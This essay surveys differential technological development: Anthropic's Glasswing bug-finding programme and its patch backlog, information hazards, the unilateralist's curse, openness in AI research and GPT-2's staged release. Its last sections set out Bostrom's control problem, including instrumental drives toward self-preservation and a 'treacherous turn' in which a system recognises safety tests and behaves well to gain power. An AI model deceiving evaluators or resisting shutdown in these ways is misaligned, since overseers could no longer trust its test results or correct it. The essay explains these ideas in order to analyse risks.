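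In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, the broadest tier is open to regional hospitals, small security firms and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The middle tier also allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the top tier covers systems such as power grids, with the US government helping to review applicants. When Anthropic tested the safeguards on an exercise in multi-stage attacks, the broadest tier's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. None were blocked in the middle tier, where the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. The middle tier still prohibits some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but protection from misuse depends heavily on whom Anthropic admits.

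Glasswing applies the principle, but the idea need not have come from FHI. Security researchers already had a convention of telling software makers about a flaw privately and waiting 90 days before publishing it, which also gives defenders a head start.

### 37,966 candidates, 629 patches

Project Glasswing provides an unusually detailed record of how quickly defenders can use such a head start. The public record covers open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself and volunteers often maintain. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November 2026.

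| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all candidates. Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, and only 1,862 were reviewed first, although the firms had confirmed more than 6,000 flaws. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates, and Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

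VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and is a harsh critic of the project. Both figures are correct. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws, and 217 of these have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger.

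The ledger and the dashboard show different trends. VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes in the ledger than in September. The dashboard is the better measure, and it rose by 208 patches over the same period, from the 421 that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). But Anthropic sent maintainers about 2,800 more reports in that time, or more than 13 for every new patch.

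Not all of these reports need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that of the first 34 Stenberg analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The firms' figure for confirmed flaws is also generous, since it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

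The backlog still shows a weakness in the simple theory. In the earlier example the defence arrives on a single date, but software is protected only when users install a repair, which may be months after a model finds the flaw. Glasswing made finding flaws much faster and left the people who repair them with more work. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) and reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

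Companies that repair their own code can be much quicker. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source repairs are therefore slower largely because projects lack people and money, and speeding up defence means paying for fixing flaws as well as finding them. Anthropic later announced $35 million in credits for this and related work in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

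It is harder to tell whether Glasswing has made software safer overall. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. This could be because defenders fixed the flaws first, or because attackers had easier ways to break in. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Todd reports that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many they had patched.

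The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that there was much of a head start, because he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers could have used those models all along. Mozilla's experience suggests he is wrong about Mythos. With Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

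### Technologies that resist sorting

The mathematician John von Neumann raised the most basic objection in 1955, long before Bostrom stated the principle. In a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought military science could be kept secret for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that several years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society, and in the example above the whole period of danger lasts half a decade.

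AI safety research has a similar problem, since work meant to make systems safer can also make them more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly so that the systems would do what people wanted. The method later helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in more money for building more capable ones. A funder who wants to follow the principle has to judge whether a project improves safety more than it speeds up the development of dangerous systems, which may not be clear for years.

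Some technologies may be impossible to classify beforehand. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Progress Forum, models a world in which nobody knows how risky a technology is before inventing it, although later inventions can make earlier ones safer. People in that world cannot choose the safest order of invention in advance. Real funders usually know more than this. They can tell a vaccine programme from a weapons programme, even if they cannot predict what a new method in basic biology will lead to.

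Defence may also be harder than attack. In his nanotechnology example, Bostrom assumed that dangerous self-replicating machines are much easier to build than a reliable defence against them. More money for the defence would then not be enough, and he concluded that countries would have to stop the technology from spreading until the defence was ready. Biology may be closer to this example than software is. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy once it is written, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be weak evidence that defenders can stop engineered pandemics.

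### Should all science go faster?

If people cannot sort technologies well, they can still ask whether science as a whole should go faster. Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an economic model to answer this for biology. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his model, faster science brings these benefits sooner, but it also brings forward a "time of perils", which begins when advances in biology let more people engineer deadly viruses and the yearly risk jumps.

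Leaving aside the end of civilisation, the benefits outweigh the new dangers as long as those dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year, which is 12 million people in a population of eight billion. Clancy compares this threshold with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them subject experts and half superforecasters with good records on short-term questions, debated catastrophic risks. Both groups expected the danger from engineered pathogens to grow. The median expert gave a 10.25% chance that one would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. Clancy finds that the yearly death rates implied by the best forecasts are well below his threshold.

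The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' figures make faster science not worth the risk for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, faster science is worthwhile unless one places an extremely high value on the distant future, though Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives may well imply a value that high.

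The result also depends on what ends the dangerous period. Clancy considers the possibility that science itself ends it, so that faster progress could get humanity through it sooner. Suppose all science in the earlier example goes twice as fast. The dangerous technology arrives in year 5 and the defence halfway through year 8, so people face two and a half years of danger and the risk falls from 9.6% to about 4.9%. But Clancy also describes a case in which the defence comes from AI companies that work largely outside academic science. If it still arrives in year 15, faster science only brings the danger forward, so people are exposed for ten years and the risk rises to about 18%.

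## Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

Decisions about what to publish can affect when a dangerous technology arrives. A laboratory that discovers how to make something harmful can keep quiet, tell a few trusted people or publish the details in a journal, which nobody can undo once others have read them. In 2011, Bostrom catalogued the harm that such knowledge can do. With two Oxford colleagues, he also explained why a secret tends to come out when many people hold it, even if all of them mean well.

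Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information can also kill people, for example by persuading them that a safe medicine causes cancer, but he leaves it out because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. The remedy is also different, since accurate information can correct a falsehood but can't make a working recipe for poison less dangerous.

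### How true information does harm

Information can travel in six ways, which Bostrom calls modes, and each has its own hazard.

| Mode | What spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | A burglar learns the combination of a safe |
| Idea | A general approach without the details | The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that a fission bomb works |
| Attention | A sign that some idea or fact is important | *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it |
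| Template | An example to imitate | A firm copies the way a rival organises its work |
| Signalling | What an action reveals about the person who does it | A good researcher avoids a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like one |
| Evocation | A vivid presentation | A loving description of a fine wine tempts a recovering alcoholic |

Attention hazards exist even when the information is already public. An attacker has many options and limited time, so a list of the weaknesses that most worry defenders shortens the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that such weapons were useful and went on to develop and use them. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological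 weapons programme.

Bostrom also sorts information hazards into six groups by their effects. Adversarial risks are the most familiar, as when an enemy obtains the design of a weapon or a rival applicant knows more and gets the job. Knowledge can also put the person who has it at a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so the opponent has to swerve to avoid a crash.

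Other true information damages markets. Sellers of used cars know more about them than buyers do, so buyers offer low prices and the owners of good cars stop selling. Some hazards depend on human irrationality. In one experiment, people guessed the number of countries in Africa after watching a wheel of fortune, and those who saw a higher number tended to guess higher. Information can also spoil something people value, as when Bostrom's grandfather hinted at the results of football matches that Bostrom's father planned to watch later.

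One of the remaining two groups covers computer systems, which can fail or cause harm through the information they handle. The other covers general progress in a field. For example, many physicists did the early work on quantum theory out of curiosity, but it laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. Bostrom applies the idea of differential technological development to knowledge, arguing that a country far ahead of its rivals may even be safer if it delays its next weapon, because the design will leak and its rivals will then have it too.

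These harms alone don't justify secrecy. Bostrom declines to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information, so anyone who cites the paper as a reason to withhold something still has to make that comparison. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, and accepts that society may still invest too little in discovering and sharing knowledge. When used-car buyers know too little, the remedy is to tell them more. He ends with two opposite attitudes, support for restricting some research and loyalty to free inquiry despite the harm, and doesn't choose between them.

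### Ten laboratories with the same secret

Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery. Publishing it would do more harm than good, and a single publication is enough to cause that harm. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one publishes.

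| Laboratories | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas set out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (FHI working paper, 2013; final journal version, 2016). They adapted it from the winner's curse in auction theory. The winner of an auction is the person with the highest estimate of what the item is worth, and the highest estimate is usually too high. In the same way, the laboratory that publishes is the one most optimistic about publishing, even though nobody in the example is selfish, careless or biased.

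The general model in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, starts with an action whose true value is V\*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates this value with an independent random error, and F(d) is the probability that an error is no greater than d. A person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good when the error is greater than −V\*. The chance of this is p = 1 − F(−V\*), and the chance that at least one of the N people makes the mistake is

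P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%.

The formula gives a low risk for obviously terrible ideas. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of ten people makes a mistake is only 1.3%. But if their errors are twice as large, the chance rises to about 50%. The curse is worst when people know little and disagree widely, which is common for new technologies and rare disasters. It also depends on people erring independently. If all ten laboratories rely on the same risk assessment and it has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of publication stays at 5%.

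Real cases are less clear-cut. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues consider it too early to say whether this was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin made one in 1859 when he imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

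The curse also works in reverse. If ten countries must all approve a good treaty, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing.

### Deferring to the group

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity as the remedy. People who want to serve the common good and who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. In the ten-laboratory example, each laboratory would have to cut its chance of a mistake from 5% to about 0.5% to bring the group's chance back down to 5%.

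Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle. The simplest is for people to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. They may still disagree, though, and with an information hazard, they may be arguing about whether to share that evidence at all.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to each other, by imagining that everyone else has decided against the action and asking whether it still looks good. In one version of the model, true values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who alone can act should do so whenever their estimate of the action's value is positive. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" expresses doubt that real people can do this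 calculation, since the value of an action rarely comes as a single number.

The third way leaves people free to believe what they like but asks them to accept a group decision, which the paper describes as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because it replaces ten chances of a mistake with one. A majority vote is better. If the ten laboratories vote and their errors are independent, the chance that six or more wrongly favour publication is about three in a million. Scientists have sometimes accepted this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

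It is less clear who should get a vote. Limiting the vote to those who have a dangerous technology favours optimists, because it excludes people who could have developed the technology but chose not to. It also excludes people who are unable to carry out an action, even though the action may affect millions of them. A vote among the leading AI companies would have both problems.

### Mavericks and whistleblowers

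Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that following their principle might not have made history go better. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks more easily than failed ones, and that Ellsberg could have included outsiders in the imaginary vote. They also argue that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm, because fear of authority has usually discouraged people from doing so.

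*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, uses this concession against them. It adds the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the abolitionist Harriet Tubman to the list of people who were right to act alone, and argues that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule. One reader replied that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, and that this assumption fails in the Pentagon Papers case, where many of those who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers exposed. The reply is convincing, but it also limits the principle, because a vote among people who hold a secret is worth little if the secret protects them.

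*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse need not affect every group whose members can act alone, because rational members can take it into account.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, another FHI researcher, accepts the theory but asks where it matters. He points out that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch dangers. Most entrepreneurs fail, but society gains when they try. He thinks individual restraint matters most when a disaster would be rare and extreme, when regulation is weak, or when a technology is new, and he thinks all three apply to future AI.

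### Three scares in biology

Lewis, then at FHI, and his co-authors applied the idea of information hazards to biology. They use three cases to show that both openness and secrecy can backfire, and they reject the usual picture of a single scale on which more openness brings progress and more secrecy brings safety.

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that had unexpectedly killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Defenders replied that without the paper, other scientists might make the same mistake with a human virus, and some experts credit it with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

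The dispute over bird flu began in 2011, after two research teams made the H5N1 virus spread between mammals in the laboratory. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, and researchers paused such work while governments and the World Health Organization debated it. Publication could help an attacker, but it could also help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Because the dispute was public, anyone could already learn from it which experiments worried the experts.

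Secrecy can itself cause problems. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had a treatment. This kept most other laboratories from working on one. It also hid a mistake about how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

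Lewis and colleagues recommend considering hazards before an experiment begins, estimating how much the results would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and releasing them in the way that most disadvantages the malicious. The best way to release them depends on who the likely attackers are. If the attackers are few and highly skilled, they can probably rediscover an easy result themselves, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, publishing the same result may give them a step that most of them could never manage alone.

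The paper uses "information hazard" in Bostrom's sense and cites him for it, which shows that the term came to biosecurity from FHI. The practice of screening for such hazards is older than the term. By 2003 a group of journals had agreed to check papers for material that people could misuse.

### Should AI research be open?

When OpenAI began in late 2015, its founders promised to share its research widely. One of them, Elon Musk, argued that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best protection against its misuse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agrees that openness about AI would probably do good in the near term and that it makes a monopoly less likely. He worries mainly about a later stage, when developers are close to building AI far more capable than people.

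If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the leading developers will be closer together. Suppose a developer needs six more months to add reliable controls to a system that otherwise works. It can wait if it has a year's lead, but if a rival is one month behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The same applies if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Unlike the danger in the mousepox case, this one doesn't require anyone to misuse what they read.

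Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly good to him, as long as it does not reveal too much else. Openness about a developer's goals and governance is generally welcome because it builds trust. Openness about capabilities helps governments prepare but may also intensify the race. For science and source code, he suggests that a developer might start open and close later, since early results will spread anyway. But he notes that a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

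Secrecy also gives more power to whoever keeps the secret. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) reported disagreement about this even among people who worked on AI safety, and considered the fear of concentrated power justified. Bostrom replies that a single developer with a large lead has room to be careful. That is true, but the developer must also want to be careful, and outsiders need a way to find out whether it is. Bostrom also argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because feedback on performance is more objective. Outside experts would therefore help most with assessing safety, but secrecy keeps them from seeing the safety work.

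### GPT-2, released in four parts

OpenAI tried a more cautious approach in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

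OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) concedes that other researchers could reproduce the work. The company hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. The announcement describes the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and does not mention information hazards. Former FHI researcher Miles Brundage co-wrote the announcement, however, and OpenAI thanked FHI's Allan Dafoe for comments on a draft.

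The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected within weeks, complaining that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model while refusing academics access, and had published a list of possible dangers without seriously analyzing them. EFF also rejected the comparison with computer security, where a software maker can patch a flaw before researchers publish it, because no company could patch society's willingness to believe fake news. Other commentators were more sympathetic. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) makes a case for release without claiming to settle the question, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defends the decision to consider misuse first.

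In May OpenAI announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions over time and share the largest with selected researchers. In a later report, the company presented this as its plan from the start, but MIT Technology Review described it as a change of position, and the February announcement had given no date for releasing the full model. OpenAI published the second version in May, the third in August and the full model in November.

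In a survey by Cornell University researchers during those nine months, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

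This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. GPT-2 may simply have been too weak to be worth misusing, and by November other organisations had released larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives some support to this explanation. It reports that people on public forums who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding. It also suggests that media attention prompted the discussion, in which case OpenAI's warning had itself created a small attention hazard.

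Attempts to copy GPT-2 also resembled the unilateralist's curse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Another group of students published a similar model anyway, partly to show that they could. Leahy's restraint did little to limit access to such a model.

A staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights (parameters). Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

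EFF's objection to the security comparison is much weaker against Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, because software makers can use the delay to fix flaws.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse, and the developer cannot recall it. Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can examine such a model properly and that a few companies should not control the technology. Developers can keep some of these benefits while reducing the risk by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

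O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

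The Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and published the model's weights in November. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the filtering cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it draws on ordinary programming skill, which the company presumably wanted to keep.

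### What the phrase came to mean

In AI research, "information hazard" has also taken on a narrower meaning. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six groups and calls one of them "information hazards". That group covers models that leak private details from their training data, correctly infer such details, or reveal sensitive information such as trade secrets. The paper puts help with cyberattacks in a separate group for malicious uses. Leaks of private information fit Bostrom's definition but are a small part of what he had in mind.

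Biosecurity specialists have kept closer to the original meaning of "information hazard". *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) warns researchers that demonstrating a weakness in practice may add to information hazards, because spreading knowledge can itself change the threat.

Legislation seems to have rarely used the phrase "information hazard". Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 uses it, and US research policy has its own term, "dual-use research of concern". SB 53 also departs from Bostrom by excluding information that is already public, which leaves out attention hazards. The exclusion is sensible, because a developer could hardly obey a law that made it responsible for repeating what is in any library. But it leaves a gap if a model picks out the most useful facts from thousands of public papers.

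Governments and companies often apply the idea without naming it, especially when they publish safety tests. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute reported that several leading models had answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. It kept the questions private and hid the models' identities behind code names such as Red and Purple. Keeping the questions private also stops developers from training on them, but readers cannot judge whether the test was any good.

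Bostrom warned in 2011 that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A company that removes a passage from a safety report may be protecting the public or hiding an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell which. One remedy is to let independent experts see the full version, but they need enough access to notice anything the company would prefer to hide.

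SB 53 offers a more modest safeguard, letting developers protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the safety documents they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

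## The control problem of superintelligence

Bostrom's worry about openness late in AI development depends on the claim that people would struggle to control a system far more capable than they are. He set out the main argument in a 2012 paper and developed it at much greater length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

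In the book, Bostrom treats control as an extreme case of the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when one person hires another whose interests differ. Whoever pays for an AI project has this problem with the engineers and can manage it through contracts, supervision and dismissal. The engineers have the same problem with the machine, but those tools may fail if the machine can outthink its supervisors.

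### What came before 2012

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he said little about how to make it docile.

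Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, took up that question from about 2001 under the name "Friendly AI". He wanted to know how to build a machine whose goals would stay good while it rewrote itself. He also warned against assuming that machines have human motives. In his chapter for the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, he compared this mistake to old science fiction covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if an alien would find her attractive.

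In the same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and says his own treatment has the same underlying idea. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

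Bostrom had given a brief warning in 2002, then published a paper in 2003 that describes a superintelligence turning the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclip factories. The institute's contribution was therefore to separate the argument into named steps, state the conditions for each, and work through the possible remedies in one book.

### Almost any goal at any level of intelligence

The argument begins with a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A very intelligent agent could in principle care about human welfare, about counting the grains of sand on a beach, or about calculating the decimals of pi.

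He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. The thesis is fairly easy to accept under this definition. If a programmer reversed the scoring in a strong chess program, the program would look for the worst move as skilfully as it used to look for the best.

Bostrom draws on David Hume to answer the common objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that such goals are pointless. Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If so, a machine could know everything about ethics and still not care. Bostrom adds that even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

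Bostrom borrows a character from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain normally, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and planning is what would make a machine powerful.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis at FHI in *General Purpose Intelligence*, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal are physically possible.

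Neither paper shows that a dangerous combination is likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Showing that a superintelligence probably will have a terrible goal, and not just that it could, requires evidence about how developers build AI.

### Why a harmless goal could lead to harm

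Bostrom argues that even a machine whose only final goal is to calculate pi might be unsafe, because some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and lists five such goals, each with exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
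| Keeping its final goals | If its goals change, it will stop pursuing the present ones | Adopting a new goal would make others trust it |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It can rely on expert advice, or improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or it has no cheap way to use them |

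All of this requires only that the machine predict it will calculate fewer decimals if someone switches it off or changes its goal, not that it fear death or enjoy power.

A modest goal may not make a superintelligent machine safe. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check that it counted correctly. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the machine's goal includes no penalty for checking, it never has a reason to stop. But if each check counts as much as losing 0.05 percentage points, it stops after two. Since this small penalty removes the danger in the example, the danger there comes from a goal that counts only success.

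The most alarming version of the thesis applies to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. It could send out self-copying spacecraft and gather resources from much of the observable universe with little effort. He says that strategic considerations complicate the thesis for agents with similarly powerful rivals, in ways that nobody fully understands.

### How fast, and how far ahead

In *Superintelligence* Bostrom therefore spends several chapters on whether one system could get so far ahead. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

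rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. While people do the work, optimisation power grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, that intelligence then grows exponentially. For example, a system that improves itself by 10% a month doubles its ability about every seven months.

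The result is very different if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rises in proportion to intelligence. Each month's gain is then always a tenth of the original level, so the first doubling takes ten months, the second takes 20 and the third takes 40. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast transition more likely than a slow one, and that a fast one would probably give a single project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. The equation alone doesn't settle how fast the transition would be, because that depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which researchers have to measure.

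### Good behaviour while weak

A system that behaves well under close watch while it is still weak might not be safe to release. Bostrom's 2012 paper explains why with the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate pi. The machine may cooperate with people for as long as that helps, but if it later expects to calculate more decimals by destroying people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". In the book he named this the treacherous turn and added that the machine may foresee it. The machine would then have a reason to behave well during testing, so that people give it more power.

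A safety test provides no evidence about a system's goals if dangerous systems pass it as often as safe ones. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a system has dangerous goals, and a safe system passes their test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system can't recognise the test and passes 30% of the time, one pass lowers the evaluators' estimate of danger to 7%, and three independent passes lower it to 0.7%. But if a dangerous system recognises the test and behaves as a safe one would, it also passes 99% of the time, and the estimate stays at 20% however many tests the system passes.

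Bostrom imagines how a long record of success could make people overconfident about AI safety. In his scenario, driverless vehicles crash less as they improve. From many such cases, people conclude that smarter machines are safer and dismiss anyone who still worries, but the pattern holds only until a system is clever enough to deceive them.

A reasonable objection is that deception is a skill, so systems that are bad at it should appear before systems that are good at it, and their clumsy attempts would warn developers. The warning would help only if developers treated it as a sign of a deeper problem. Developers in a hurry might just train the system until the visible misbehaviour stopped, which could remove the dangerous goal or teach the system to hide it better.

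### Two families of remedy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides possible remedies for the control problem into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

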